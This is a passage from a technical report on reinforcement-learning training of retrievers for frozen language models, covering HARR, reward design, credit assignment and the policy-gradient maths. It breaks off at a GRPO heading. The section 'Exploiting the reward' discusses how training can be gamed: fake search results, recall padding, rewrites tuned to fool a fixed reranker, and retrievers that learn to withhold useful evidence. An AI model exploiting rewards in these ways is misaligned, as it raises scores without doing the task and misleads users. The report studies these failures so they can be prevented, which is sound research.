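HARR also freezes the document encoder. Its larger encoder has 4 billion parameters, over 30 times as many as the retriever in the *Atlas* estimate, so re-embedding the collection would take far more compute. Zhou and Chen instead use an index of the words in each passage, which does not depend on the retriever's weights.

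When the document encoder is frozen, training can change the question's embedding but not the passages' embeddings. In the mile example, the question's embedding is (0.9, 0.4, 0.1). If training moves it to (0.8, 0.2, 0.5), the running passage scores 0.92 and the car passage 0.89, so their order reverses. This works because the two passages have clearly different embeddings. Passages that mislead a generator often closely resemble passages with the right answer, and the encoder may give the two nearly identical embeddings. The retriever then has to distinguish them by a very small difference, which training cannot increase.

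### When one query has two meanings

Some questions need several searches. In HARR's setting, the language model writes a sub-query, the retriever returns three passages, and the model summarises what it found. It then writes another sub-query or gives its final answer. The whole sequence receives a single reward at the end.

A sub-query can be ambiguous on its own. In an example from *AgentIR* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a language model uses the sub-query "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric" to search for a Grammy-winning musician who produced a track in the back room of a small studio, in a genre with a "euphoric finale". A retriever that receives only the sub-query treats it as a search for video game studios.

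Suppose the same sub-query comes up in a search about a game developer. Passages on game studios lead to a good reward in that search and a bad one in the search for the musician. A retriever that receives only the sub-query has to give these passages the same probability both times, so training raises that probability after one search and lowers it after the other. This is called state aliasing, because two situations that call for different choices have the same *state*, the information on which a policy bases its choice.

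HARR's solution is to add the retrieval history to the state. If $q_t$ is the current sub-query and $o_t$ the model's summary of what the search found, the state is

$$s_t=(\mathcal{H}_{t-1},\,q_t),\qquad \mathcal{H}_t=(q_0,\,q_1,o_1,\,\dots,\,q_t,o_t)$$

where $q_0$ is the original question. The query encoder turns all of this text into one embedding, and the retriever scores passages against that embedding instead of the sub-query's.

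Zhang and colleagues do not say how often different histories lead to identical sub-queries. Their evidence that the history helps is that training with it produces larger gradients, which they interpret as a stronger learning signal. This evidence is weak because noisy gradients can also be large. The history might help mainly by clarifying vague sub-queries, even if no two sub-queries are identical.

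Other experiments support adding some context but also suggest that HARR may add too much. *ITER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained retrievers for a search agent, a language model that searches repeatedly on its own. With the current sub-query alone, the agent answered 72.0% of one set of questions correctly. Adding the main question and earlier sub-queries raised this to 79.3%, but also adding notes on what the agent had learned from each document lowered it to 75.7%. On a harder test set, BrowseComp-Plus, the same three versions scored 45.3%, 45.7% and 43.5%. HARR's history includes summaries much like those notes.

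*AgentIR* found a similar pattern on BrowseComp-Plus with the same agent. The agent scored 59.4% when the retriever received only the sub-query and 66.3% when it also received the agent's latest reasoning. With all the earlier queries, reasoning and documents that would fit, the score was only 60.0%. One likely reason is that old text contains wrong guesses. In the search for the musician, the agent at one point suspected Jesper Kyd, but the right answer was Otto Knows. Its later reasoning no longer mentioned Kyd, but a full history would have kept the retriever searching for him.

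Both papers use retrievers trained by contrastive learning, so the results may not carry over exactly to reinforcement learning. HARR's experiments compare the full history with no history and do not test a shorter history.

### What HARR gained

Zhang and colleagues tested HARR with two frozen generators. One was Qwen3-8B in a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and calling tools, here the retriever. The other was Search-R1, a version of Qwen2.5-7B already trained by reinforcement learning to search while it reasons. The retrievers were Qwen3-Embedding-4B and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. The questions came from Natural Questions, where one search is often enough, and HotpotQA, where the answer requires combining facts from more than one page.

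Training lasted 100 steps, with the F1 of the final answer as the reward. For each question, HARR sampled eight sequences of searches, and an algorithm called GRPO compared their rewards. If all eight earn the same reward, the comparison favors none of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained only on questions for which the untrained policy's rewards varied, but they tested on the complete development sets.

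A run took between 1.1 and 3.1 hours on a machine with eight A100 GPUs. Training the smaller retriever needed less than 32 GB of GPU memory. The table gives F1 as a percentage for the untrained retriever, for one trained with REPLUG's supervised method and for HARR:

| Generator | Retriever | Questions | Untrained | REPLUG | HARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 4B | HotpotQA | 40.42 | 40.91 | 41.55 |
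| ReAct | 4B | Natural Questions | 43.86 | 43.77 | 44.56 |
| ReAct | 0.6B | HotpotQA | 37.47 | 37.04 | 38.14 |
| ReAct | 0.6B | Natural Questions | 40.46 | 40.58 | 40.72 |
| **ReAct average** | | | 40.55 | 40.57 | 41.24 |
| Search-R1 | 4B | HotpotQA | 50.48 | 50.90 | 51.02 |
| Search-R1 | 4B | Natural Questions | 53.61 | 53.52 | 54.45 |
| Search-R1 | 0.6B | HotpotQA | 47.81 | 47.67 | 48.63 |
| Search-R1 | 0.6B | Natural Questions | 50.08 | 50.27 | 50.07 |
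| **Search-R1 average** | | | 50.50 | 50.59 | 51.04 |

The gains over the untrained retriever were consistent but small, averaging 0.69 points with ReAct and 0.54 with Search-R1, and the largest was 1.13. Search-R1 with the smaller retriever did not improve on Natural Questions, where F1 stayed level and exact match fell from 40.92 to 40.87. REPLUG did slightly better than HARR there and also had the higher exact-match score for Search-R1 with the larger retriever on HotpotQA, 40.39 against 40.30.

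Zhang and colleagues count 18 of 20 scores on which HARR beat the untrained retriever. But four of the 20 are averages of the others, and exact match and F1 grade the same answers, so there are only eight separate comparisons. HARR did better in seven of them. The paper reports no error bars or repeated runs, so the smallest differences could easily be chance.

Switching to a larger retriever helped more than training the smaller one. With ReAct on HotpotQA, HARR raised the smaller retriever's F1 from 37.47 to 38.14, while the larger one reached 40.42 without training. HARR also improved the larger retriever and adds no components to the finished system, so it is still useful to someone who already has the best retriever they can run.

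### Which part of HARR helps?

Zhang and colleagues also removed the history and the reinforcement learning in turn, using the ReAct agent. These are the average F1 scores:

| | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Without reinforcement learning | 40.55 | 40.18 |
| With reinforcement learning | 40.77 | 41.24 |

They call reinforcement learning the main source of the gains, because removing it from the full system lowers the score by 1.06 points, while removing the history lowers it by only 0.47. But much of the 1.06-point drop occurs because an untrained encoder handles the history badly. On HotpotQA, giving the history to the untrained smaller retriever lowered F1 from 37.47 to 35.74. Unfamiliar input probably also explains why rewards fell at the start of HARR's training before they rose. Reinforcement learning alone improved on the original retriever by only 0.22 points, and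 the rest of the 0.69-point gain required both reinforcement learning and the history.

This matters for the comparison with REPLUG, which did not receive the history. When neither method used the history, reinforcement learning averaged 40.77 and REPLUG 40.57, and each was ahead in two of the four settings. HARR's full lead over REPLUG is therefore not good evidence that learning from rewards beats supervised training. A fairer test would give both methods the history.

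Li and colleagues compared two ways of using the same quality score to train a retriever for translation. The first used Plackett-Luce sampling and trained the translator and retriever together. The second kept the translator fixed, tried candidate documents one at a time and trained the retriever to prefer the one that gave the best translation. They measured quality with an error score, where values closer to zero are better. From English to Chinese, the score was −4.58 with the original retriever, −4.41 with sampling and −4.27 with one-at-a-time trials. From English to German, the scores were −5.98, −5.89 and −5.54, in the same order.

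Li and colleagues attribute the weaker result to credit assignment, the problem of working out which choices earned a reward. In the sampled version, one reward covered every word the translator produced as well as a few choices of document. This should be less of a problem for HARR because its generator is frozen. But HARR still uses a single reward for every passage in every search, so choosing a misleading passage can be rewarded when the other passages made the right answer possible.

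HARR's results also don't show how many damaging passages it removed. Exact match and F1 measure only the final answer, which can improve because the retriever dropped a misleading passage, found a missing fact or led the model to write a better second sub-query. These metrics can also miss an improvement. If HARR replaced a misleading passage with a harmless one and the generator abstained instead of giving a false answer, the exact-match score would still be zero. Running the with-and-without test on the passages retrieved before and after training would directly measure the change in damaging passages.

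## Designing the reward

Exact match gives a false answer and an abstention the same score. The reward has to score a false answer lower than an abstention to discourage the retriever from returning damaging documents.

### Signals for scoring an answer

Training can use several signals to score an answer, and each can give a high score to passages that did harm:

| Signal | What it needs | How damaging passages can still score well |
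|---|---|---|
| Exact match | A reference answer | The generator guesses right, as it often will on yes-or-no questions |
| Token F1 | A reference answer | The false answer shares words with the reference |
| Answer containment | A reference answer | The answer lists several candidates, one of them right |
| Probability of the correct answer | A reference answer and token probabilities | The right answer becomes likelier, but a wrong one is still the likeliest |
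| Semantic similarity | A reference answer and a model that compares meanings | The false answer is of the right kind, such as another date |
| Language-model judge | A second model, preferably with a reference answer | The judge has no reference and trusts the same false passage |
| Human feedback | People to check the answers | The answer is plausible and nobody checks it carefully |

Zhang and colleagues define token F1, the reward in HARR, as

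$$\mathrm{F1}(y,y^*)=\frac{2\,|T(y)\cap T(y^*)|}{|T(y)|+|T(y^*)|}$$

Here $T(y)$ is the set of tokens in the answer and $T(y^*)$ the set in the reference. Suppose the question is where Alexander Fleming studied, the reference is "University of London" and the generator guesses "Oxford University". If each word is a token, the guess and the reference share one token, so F1 is 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4. "I cannot answer" scores 0. The retriever therefore earns more reward for a passage that prompted the wrong guess than for one that led to an abstention.

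Adding signals together doesn't necessarily fix this. In *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a reranker against a frozen generator, using the sum of exact match, F1 and a "Hit" score as the reward. Hit is 1 if the response contains the reference answer and −1 if it doesn't. An exactly correct answer earns 3 and an abstention earns −1. The false answer "Oxford University" earns 0 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, which is still more than the abstention earns.

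Exact match also gives no guidance when every list of passages leads to a wrong answer. Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing User Profiles via Contextual Bandits for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Personalization*, used a finer signal to choose records from a user's history for a frozen model. Their reward is the log-probability of the reference answer given the question $q$ and the list $P$:

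$$R=\log p(y^*\mid q,P)=\sum_j \log p(y^*_j\mid q,P,y^*_{<j})$$

The reward can be the natural log of the probability that the language model assigns to the right answer. If that probability is 0.01 with one list of documents and 0.3 with another, the rewards are −4.6 and −1.2, even if the model would answer wrongly both times. Yuan and colleagues found that this reward worked better than the task's own metric. But like REPLUG, it needs a probability that an API may not provide.

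The log-probability of the right answer also doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is split between wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose that with one passage, the model gives the right answer with probability 0.3, gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and abstains with probability 0.1. With another passage, these probabilities are 0.2, 0.05 and 0.75. The first passage earns the higher reward, although it causes twelve times as many wrong answers.

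Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *DynamicRAG*, combined five signals to train a reranker that chooses how many documents to pass on:

$$r=\alpha\,\mathrm{EM}+\beta\,\mathrm{BERTScore}+\gamma\,\mathrm{ROUGE}+\frac{\lambda}{1+\mathrm{length}}+\delta\,\mathrm{Judge}$$

BERTScore compares the meaning of the answer with that of the reference, ROUGE counts overlapping words and phrases, and a language model acts as the judge. The fourth term favours short answers. If length is counted in words, a wrong answer of one word gets $0.5\lambda$ from this term, and a nine-word abstention gets only $0.1\lambda$. BERTScore can also favour a wrong answer over an abstention, because a wrong date resembles the right date more closely than "I cannot answer" does.

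A judge model given the reference answer and clear instructions can recognise paraphrases and separate abstentions from errors, but it requires an extra model call for every trial. People can do this too, but they are slow. Yuan and colleagues sampled 32 lists per training example, so scoring 1,000 examples by hand would take 32,000 judgements. RRAML suggests training a reward model to predict the score, which would reduce that number, but the model's mistakes would become part of the reward.

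### Exploiting the reward

A policy exploits a reward when training raises the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Systems that train a language model to search have to guard against invented evidence. *SEEDS* (2026), for example, counts only text that the search tool inserted, so the model can't earn a bonus by writing a fake search result. A retriever working with a frozen generator writes no text, so it can exploit the reward only through the passages it chooses.

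The retriever could still exploit this reward. For example, Mazuryk and colleagues found that random passages helped Llama 3 mostly because of the test's settings. A retriever trained with those settings would learn to add random passages, and the benefit would disappear once someone corrected the settings.

Rewards for finding evidence can also be exploited. A system can raise recall, the share of relevant documents it finds, just by retrieving more documents. *DynaSearcher* (2025) adds a penalty for excessive searching to prevent this. *QReason* (2026) trains a model to rewrite queries and scores the rewrites with one fixed reranker. It adds a second reward based on known relevant passages, because the model might otherwise learn rewrites that score well with that reranker but have little to do with the evidence.

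A higher training reward can come with worse performance on new data. In *TRIO* (2026), which trains the model that writes the answers, a single reward produced higher training scores than a two-stage design but did 17% worse on datasets outside the training set. For a retriever, useful checks include scoring the answers with a different metric and testing the passages with a different generator and prompt.

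### Separating useless passages from damaging ones

The question about the colour of Napoléon's horse shows what a reward for correctness misses. Suppose the generator abstains when it has no evidence but accepts the passage about Joséphine's horse:

| Passage | Outcome | Reward of 0 or 1 | Reward of +1, 0 or −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the colour of Napoléon's horse | Correct | 1 | +1 |
| Has nothing to do with horses | Abstained | 0 | 0 |
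| Describes Joséphine's horse | Wrong | 0 | −1 |

The first reward gives the useless passage and the damaging one the same score. The second scores the damaging one lower, so training favors the useless passage when the retriever can't find a good one.

*AdMem* (2026) argues against negative scores. In its memory system for AI agents, an entry's estimated usefulness never falls below zero. Entries that keep appearing alongside failures drop to zero, and the system eventually deletes them, along with entries that never help. A negative score would add nothing because the system never has to choose between two bad entries. But a retriever that must always return five passages has to choose between bad ones when it finds fewer than five good ones.

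The three-valued reward only helps if the generator sometimes abstains. If it always answers, the reward is either +1 or −1, which is twice the 0/1 reward minus one, and training favours the same passages as before. Some models rarely abstain, as Falcon-3-3B's results showed. The scoring program also has to recognise abstentions, which is easiest if the prompt requires a fixed phrase. If the program relies on exact match, a correct answer in unexpected words scores −1 instead of the 0 it would get under the 0/1 reward.

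### When withholding evidence pays

A false answer may be much worse than no answer, for example in a medical setting, so a designer might set the penalty at $-\lambda$ instead of −1. Suppose a passage leads to the right answer with probability $p$ and to a wrong one otherwise. Its expected reward is

$$p-\lambda(1-p)$$

An irrelevant passage that makes the generator abstain earns 0. It therefore becomes the better choice when

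$$p<\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A passage has a positive expected reward only if it leads to the right answer more than 50% of the time with a penalty of 1, 80% with a penalty of 4, and 90% with a penalty of 9. If the best passage in the collection leads to the right answer 75% of the time, its expected reward is 0.5 with a penalty of 1 and −0.25 with a penalty of 4. With the heavier penalty, training teaches the retriever to return something irrelevant instead of that passage.

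Giving partial credit for abstention has the same effect as penalizing wrong answers. If the rewards are 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer, adding $\lambda$ to each and dividing by $1+\lambda$ gives 1, $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ and 0. Giving an abstention 0.8 points is therefore equivalent to a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), which trains the generator itself, penalizes only answers with incorrect content and uses a separate term to preserve the original model's correct answers.

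Abstaining at 75% is reasonable if one false answer does as much harm as four right answers do good. But the retriever causes the abstention by withholding the evidence, so the user never learns that a useful passage exists. Once the retriever favours irrelevant passages, it samples the useful one less often and has fewer chances to learn when that passage helps. One way to detect this is to measure how often the system abstains when some passage in the candidate pool would have led to the right answer.

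### Which passage did the harm?

HARR gives all the passages in a list the same reward. This works in principle, since a shared reward still gives a valid estimate of the gradient, as Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CASI*. A misleading passage will tend to appear in lists with low rewards, so its probability will fall. But this takes many samples, because the reward for a single list doesn't show which passage did the harm.

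Finding out requires more trials with the same passages. Let $v(S)$ be the reward when the generator reads only the set $S$, and let $A$ be the full list. Single-passage scoring tests passage $i$ alone, while leave-one-out scoring removes it from the list:

$$c_i^{\text{single}}=v(\{i\})-v(\emptyset),\qquad c_i^{\text{leave-one-out}}=v(A)-v(A\setminus\{i\})$$

A third method, the Shapley value, adds passages one at a time and records how much the reward changes when passage $i$ is added. It then averages that change over every possible order of the passages.

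The hypothetical cases below use rewards of +1, 0 and −1. In these cases, the generator abstains when it has no evidence and follows any misleading passage it receives.

| List | Passage | Single-passage | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two passages that each state the answer | Either | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Two passages that each hold half of the evidence | Either | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| One correct passage and two copies of a misleading one | Correct | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
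| One correct passage and two copies of a misleading one | Either misleading copy | −1 | 0 | −2/3 |

Leave-one-out scoring gives no credit to duplicate evidence, because the model can still use one copy when the other is removed. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) describes the same flaw when several of a language model's attempts follow the same line of reasoning. The last row shows a worse problem for this report's purpose, because removing one misleading copy changes nothing while the other remains, so neither gets any blame. This could happen regularly, since popular errors often appear on many web pages.

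Scoring each passage separately identifies the misleading copies, but it misses evidence that works only in combination and passages that help alone but hurt together. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a user who wants a relaxing film for Friday night. One record shows that the user likes to unwind with light films, and another mentions comedies suitable for young children. Either record could help, but together they may push the model towards children's films.

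The Shapley value includes all these combinations but needs many more scores. For five items, Cheng and colleagues count 6 scores with either simpler method and 31 with Shapley. For ten items, Shapley needs 1,023. Cheng and colleagues also prove that the simpler methods can't generally replace the Shapley value for lists of four or more items. With four items, for example, neither simpler method tests any pair.

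Cheng and colleagues tested these methods in advertising search, where a language model wrote five queries per request and received one reward for the combined results. They then measured the value of the ads that each trained model's queries would produce in replayed auctions:

| Training | Mean value |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.3 |
| Same reward for all five queries | 43.3 |
| Single-query scores | 55.0 |
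| Shapley values | 66.7 |

Only training with Shapley values improved on the starting model. The other results were surprisingly bad, and credit assignment may not be the only reason. Training used a faster evaluator that agreed with the replayed auctions only 59% of the time on whether adding a query helped or hurt, so some of the decline may come from models exploiting its errors. With a different evaluator, single-query scores matched the reference credits about as well as Shapley values did. Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model with leave-one-out scores, and queries for ads may behave differently from passages.

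Other approaches take less computation. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) treats every document retrieved in a successful attempt as probable evidence and reduces the penalty for failed attempts that found the same documents. But a successful attempt can include a misleading passage that happened not to cause a wrong answer. *S³-R1* (2026) averages exact match with the share of known relevant documents found, so good searches earn some reward even when the final answer is wrong. Retrieving a misleading passage doesn't lower that share, though.

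### Subtracting the score without passages

Subtracting the score that the generator gets without passages appears to penalise damage. If the generator answers correctly from memory but a passage makes it answer wrongly, a 0/1 reward falls from 0 to −1.

Subtracting the score the generator would get without a passage doesn't change what the retriever learns on average. Suppose the generator would name the right film from memory, one passage confirms that answer, and another leads it to name a wrong film. The passages' rewards are 1 and 0 before the subtraction and 0 and −1 afterwards, so the first is still better by one point.

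The general reason is that the score without passages, $b(q)$, depends on the question and not on the passages the retriever chose. Its contribution to the expected policy gradient is

$$b(q)\sum_a \pi(a\mid q)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid q)=b(q)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid q)=b(q)\,\nabla 1=0$$

The probabilities of all possible lists add up to 1, so the last gradient is zero. Subtracting the score of an ordinary search has the same limitation. The search system s3 does this in its "Gain Beyond RAG" reward, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025). Such a baseline can make training less noisy, but it doesn't give the retriever any more reason to prefer useless passages to damaging ones. In HARR it would have no effect, because the algorithm already subtracts the average reward for each question.

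The score without passages matters if it changes the size of the penalty. For example, a designer could penalise a wrong answer only when the generator would have been right without passages. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related idea to train a search agent, with a heavy penalty when the agent replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. For a retriever, such a penalty would target damage directly, but it would give no extra protection on questions that the generator can't answer from memory, where people most need retrieval.

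### FFRR

An early system, FFRR (Fine-grained Feedback with Reinforcement Retrieval), combines scores for single passages with a score for the whole list. Zhang and Gao built it to help a black-box model judge whether news claims are true (*Reinforcement Retrieval Leveraging Fine-grained Feedback for Fact Checking News Claims*, 2024). The model was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, whose API returned a score for each possible label.

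Zhang and Gao give as one example the claim "Bruce Lee died from drinking too much water", which fact-checkers labelled "Unproven". An ordinary search mostly finds stories about a report that Lee may have drunk too much water on the day he died and that his kidneys couldn't get rid of it. These stories are on topic but could lead the language model to accept the claim. Zhang and Gao wanted the retriever to look beyond the top results for evidence about other possible causes of death.

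Document-level training uses the claim itself as the search query:

1. The retriever finds 20 candidate documents.
2. It picks documents by an epsilon-greedy rule. With probability 0.1 it picks any of the 20 at random, and otherwise it samples from its top three.
3. The language model reads the claim with each chosen document separately. The score it gives the true label, here "Unproven", is that document's reward.
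4. Sampling can stop once the true label has the highest total score across the documents chosen so far.
5. The model reads up to three of the chosen documents together, and its score for the true label becomes the final reward.

In question-level training, the language model first splits the claim into questions, such as "Who is Bruce Lee?" and "Did Bruce Lee drink water before he died?" The retriever finds the best document for each question, and the model scores the true label with each document in turn. Training favours questions whose documents scored low, because those questions need better evidence. The model also reads the documents for the selected questions together to produce a final reward.

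The full system alternates between the two levels. After training, it needs no rewards and gives the model the top document for each of up to three questions.

Zhang and Gao argue that the true label corrects for the bias a language model can introduce into the rewards. If the model is biased toward accepting the Bruce Lee claim, it gives the true label, "Unproven", a low score with most documents, so the retriever has to find stronger evidence to get a higher reward.

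This works if the bias lowers every document's score by about the same amount, because it then acts like the constant baseline described above, but it fails if the bias depends on the document. If the model is swayed by confident writing, confident documents would earn higher rewards whether or not their evidence was good. A document that merely called Lee's death mysterious might also raise the score for "Unproven" without saying anything about water. And if the model is already biased towards the true label, even useless documents earn high rewards. Zhang and Gao acknowledge that the model's biases could skew the reward.

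They tested FFRR on RAWFC, which has three labels from the fact-checking site Snopes, and LIAR-RAW, which has six labels from PolitiFact. They had removed documents that gave away the fact-checkers' verdicts. The table gives F1 as a percentage, which here combines precision and recall for each label and has nothing to do with overlapping words:

| Method | RAWFC | LIAR-RAW |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without retrieval | 48.5 | 27.0 |
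| REPLUG, both levels | 54.6 | 29.6 |
| Untrained retriever, searching with the claim | 55.7 | 30.1 |
| Untrained retriever, searching with questions | 53.0 | 28.5 |
| FFRR, document level | 55.8 | 31.3 |
| FFRR, question level | 55.1 | 30.4 |
| FFRR, both levels | 57.0 | 33.5 |

The full FFRR system searches with questions, and training improved these searches by 4.0 points on RAWFC and 5.0 on LIAR-RAW. But an untrained retriever did better searching with the claim than with questions, and FFRR's lead over that version was 1.3 points on RAWFC and 3.4 on LIAR-RAW. The RAWFC test set has only 200 claims, so the lead there amounts to a few claims. The LIAR-RAW result is more convincing because its test set has 1,251 claims.

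Zhang and Gao also tested the rewards separately. Removing the final reward lowered F1 on both datasets, and training on the final reward alone did poorly. This supports combining the two kinds of score, since single-document scores don't measure how documents work together and the final reward doesn't separate the effects of individual documents.

FFRR has no separate penalty for misleading the model. If the correct label is "Unproven" and the model gives it a score of 0.1 after reading a document, the document earns a reward of 0.1 whether the model puts the rest on "True" or spreads it across the other labels. In a random sample of 50 claims that FFRR got wrong, the most common problem, found in 48% of cases, was a retrieved document that didn't answer its question. Zhang and Gao don't report how often a document changed a correct verdict into a wrong one.

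### Recent rewards with penalties

Several rewards from 2025 and 2026 subtract points for bad retrieval, but they generally don't measure damage. SEEDS penalises a search agent for opening documents labelled negative. On Natural Questions, the positive documents are those that contain the reference answer, so a misleading document and a harmless irrelevant one can carry the same negative label. *Erase to Improve* (2025) subtracts points for retrieving the same documents again.

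*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) comes closer to measuring damage. It divides the value of a summary among its source documents, and a document that lowers the value on average gets a negative share. The paper treats this as a sign that the system shouldn't have retrieved the document. However, it proposes the method for valuing documents, not for training a retriever.

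Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, penalise answers that look false from inside the generator. Their reward is

$$R=\alpha\,\mathrm{F1}-\lambda H$$

where $H$ is an estimated risk of hallucination between 0 and 1. To calculate it, they record the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of the model that pass information between tokens. They measure the size of each head's output at every token of the answer, average the results and feed them to a small network. That network learned from pairs of true and false answers to the same questions. On new pairs, it would give a randomly chosen false answer a higher risk than a randomly chosen true one about 76% of the time.

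This method requires open weights, because a black-box API doesn't expose the outputs of attention heads. Jia and colleagues also trained small add-on modules to plan the query, select evidence and write the answer. The underlying model stayed frozen, but training the answer-writing module still changed the generator. Performance fell most when they stopped training that module, so much of the improvement probably came from changes to the generator.

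With Qwen3-8B, 21.2% of answers contained unsupported claims, one kind of hallucination, compared with 32.0% for the best competing system on that measure. But a false answer copied from a misleading passage doesn't count as unsupported, so the result doesn't show whether the system avoided damaging documents.

F1 penalises additions to a correct answer just as much when they are true and supported by the passage as when they are unsupported. Jia and colleagues make a different criticism, arguing that F1 barely penalises unsupported additions. Their example is an answer that gives the right completion date for the Eiffel Tower, 1889, and then adds details about rivets and iron parts that the evidence doesn't mention. But if the reference is "1889", those details lower F1 from about 0.25 to less than 0.1, which is a substantial penalty.

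## Learning when the language model gives no gradients

Adjusting a retriever's weights to increase a reward normally requires differentiating through every step between the retriever's choice and the reward. One of those steps is the generator, and a black-box generator provides no derivatives. Policy-gradient algorithms avoid the problem by differentiating only the probability of the retriever's choice.

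### From a reward to a gradient

Suppose the retriever picks the list of passages $a$ for question $q$, and the generator then writes the answer $y$, which earns the reward $r(y)$. With $\eta$ again for the retriever's weights and $\theta$ for the generator's, the average reward is

$$J(\eta)=\sum_a \pi_\eta(a\mid q)\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid q,a)\,r(y)$$

Only $\pi_\eta$ depends on the retriever's weights. Training changes how often each list reaches the generator, but not how the generator responds to a given list. Let $R(a)$ be the inner sum, which is the average reward for list $a$. Since the derivative of $\log x$ is $1/x$, the gradient of $\pi_\eta$ equals $\pi_\eta$ times the gradient of its logarithm, so

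$$\nabla_\eta J=\sum_a R(a)\,\nabla_\eta\pi_\eta(a\mid q)=\sum_a \pi_\eta(a\mid q)\,R(a)\,\nabla_\eta\log\pi_\eta(a\mid q)$$

The last sum is an average over the lists that the retriever picks, so sampling can estimate it. Subtracting a baseline $b$ that doesn't depend on the chosen list leaves the average unchanged, as with the score without passages. The result is

$$\nabla_\eta J=\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla_\eta\log\pi_\eta(a\mid q)\big]$$

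This is the score-function gradient. (In statistics, $\nabla\log\pi$ is called the score function, which has nothing to do with the retriever's scores for passages.)

The generator affects this formula only through $r$. Running the generator once samples an answer from $p_\theta$, and training doesn't require the value of $p_\theta$ or its derivative. The program that grades the answer doesn't have to be differentiable either, so it could count matching words, call a judge model or wait for a person to enter a mark.

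### One step by hand

Suppose the retriever picks one passage from three. The misleading passage scores 1.2, the supporting one 1.0 and the harmless one 0.2. With a temperature of 1, the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.457, 0.374 and 0.168. Their rewards are −1, +1 and 0 respectively, so the average reward is −0.457 + 0.374 = −0.083.

For a softmax, the derivative of $\log\pi(a)$ with respect to a passage's score $s_j$ is $1-\pi_j$ if $j$ is the chosen passage and $-\pi_j$ otherwise. Averaging over the three possible choices gives

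$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s_j}=\pi_j\,(r_j-J)$$

A passage's score therefore rises if its reward is above average and falls if it is below. The supporting passage's gradient is 0.374 × (1 + 0.083) = 0.405. A step of size 1 adds each gradient to the matching score:

| Passage | Old score | Old probability | Reward | Change in score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 1.2 | 0.457 | −1 | −0.419 | 0.291 |
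| Supporting | 1.0 | 0.374 | +1 | +0.405 | 0.544 |
| Harmless | 0.2 | 0.168 | 0 | +0.014 | 0.165 |

The average reward rises from −0.083 to 0.253, and the supporting passage is now the most likely choice. The harmless passage's score also rises, but it becomes slightly less likely to be chosen because the supporting passage's score rises much more.

A real retriever can't adjust the three scores independently. Ordinary backpropagation carries the gradient from the scores into the encoder's weights, and changing those weights also changes passage scores for other questions. HARR's softmax temperature of 0.05 multiplies the gradient on each score by 20.

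The exact calculation needs the reward for every possible choice. That takes 30 generator calls per question when the retriever picks one passage from a pool of 30, and 24,360 when it picks an ordered list of three.

### REINFORCE and the baseline

REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, estimates the gradient from samples. The retriever draws a list, the generator answers, and the software multiplies $\nabla\log\pi$ for that list by the reward. If the retriever draws the misleading passage in the example, the three scores change by −0.543, +0.374 and +0.168. The harmless passage's score rises only because the misleading one did badly, even though the generator never saw the harmless one. If the retriever draws the harmless passage, the reward is 0 and no score changes. The average of these estimates over many draws approaches the exact gradient, but the estimate from a single draw can be far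 from it.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces this noise. Suppose a judge gave the three answers 9, 11 and 10 points instead of −1, +1 and 0. The differences are the same, so the exact gradient is too. But without a baseline, drawing the misleading passage would raise its score by 9 × 0.543 = 4.9. Training would correct this only by raising the other passages' scores even more when it drew them. With the average reward of 9.92 as the baseline, drawing the misleading passage lowers its score by 0.50 instead. In this example, the baseline cuts the variance of the gradient estimate by a factor of more than 500.

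With rewards of −1, +1 and 0, the average is already close to zero, so subtracting it makes almost no difference. The baseline matters most when rewards share a large common part. This happens when some questions are easy with nearly any passages and others are hard with all of them, so a good baseline varies by question.

### PPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gets such a baseline from a critic, a second network trained to predict the average reward for each question. The reward minus the critic's prediction $V(q)$ is the advantage $A$. When one question involves several searches, PPO usually calculates the advantage with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which combines the critic's predictions at successive steps.

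PPO also lets training use each batch of answers several times. This is attractive when every answer costs a generator call, but after one update the samples come from an outdated policy. PPO corrects for this with the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the chosen list, and limits how much the objective can gain from changing that ratio:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\big],\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_\eta(a\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid q)}$$

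In the worked step, the supporting passage's probability rose from 0.374 to 0.544, a ratio of 1.45. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the objective stops growing at a ratio of 1.2, or a probability of 0.449. If the ratio moves the wrong way, the minimum keeps the unclipped term, so the gradient can still correct it.

Clipping acts only when training reuses the same samples. It doesn't limit the first update, because the ratio starts at 1. Clipping takes effect sooner for lists than for single passages, because a list's probability is the product of the probabilities of its picks. If each of three picks becomes 7% more likely, the ratio for the list is 1.07³ = 1.23, which is past the limit.

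The same objective can require very different access to the language model, depending on which component it trains. In *Erase to Improve*, the policy is the language model, so the ratio compares the probabilities of the tokens it writes, and training changes its weights. The calculation also has to exclude retrieved text, because the model didn't write it. When the policy is the retriever, the ratio contains only the retriever's probabilities.

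### GRPO

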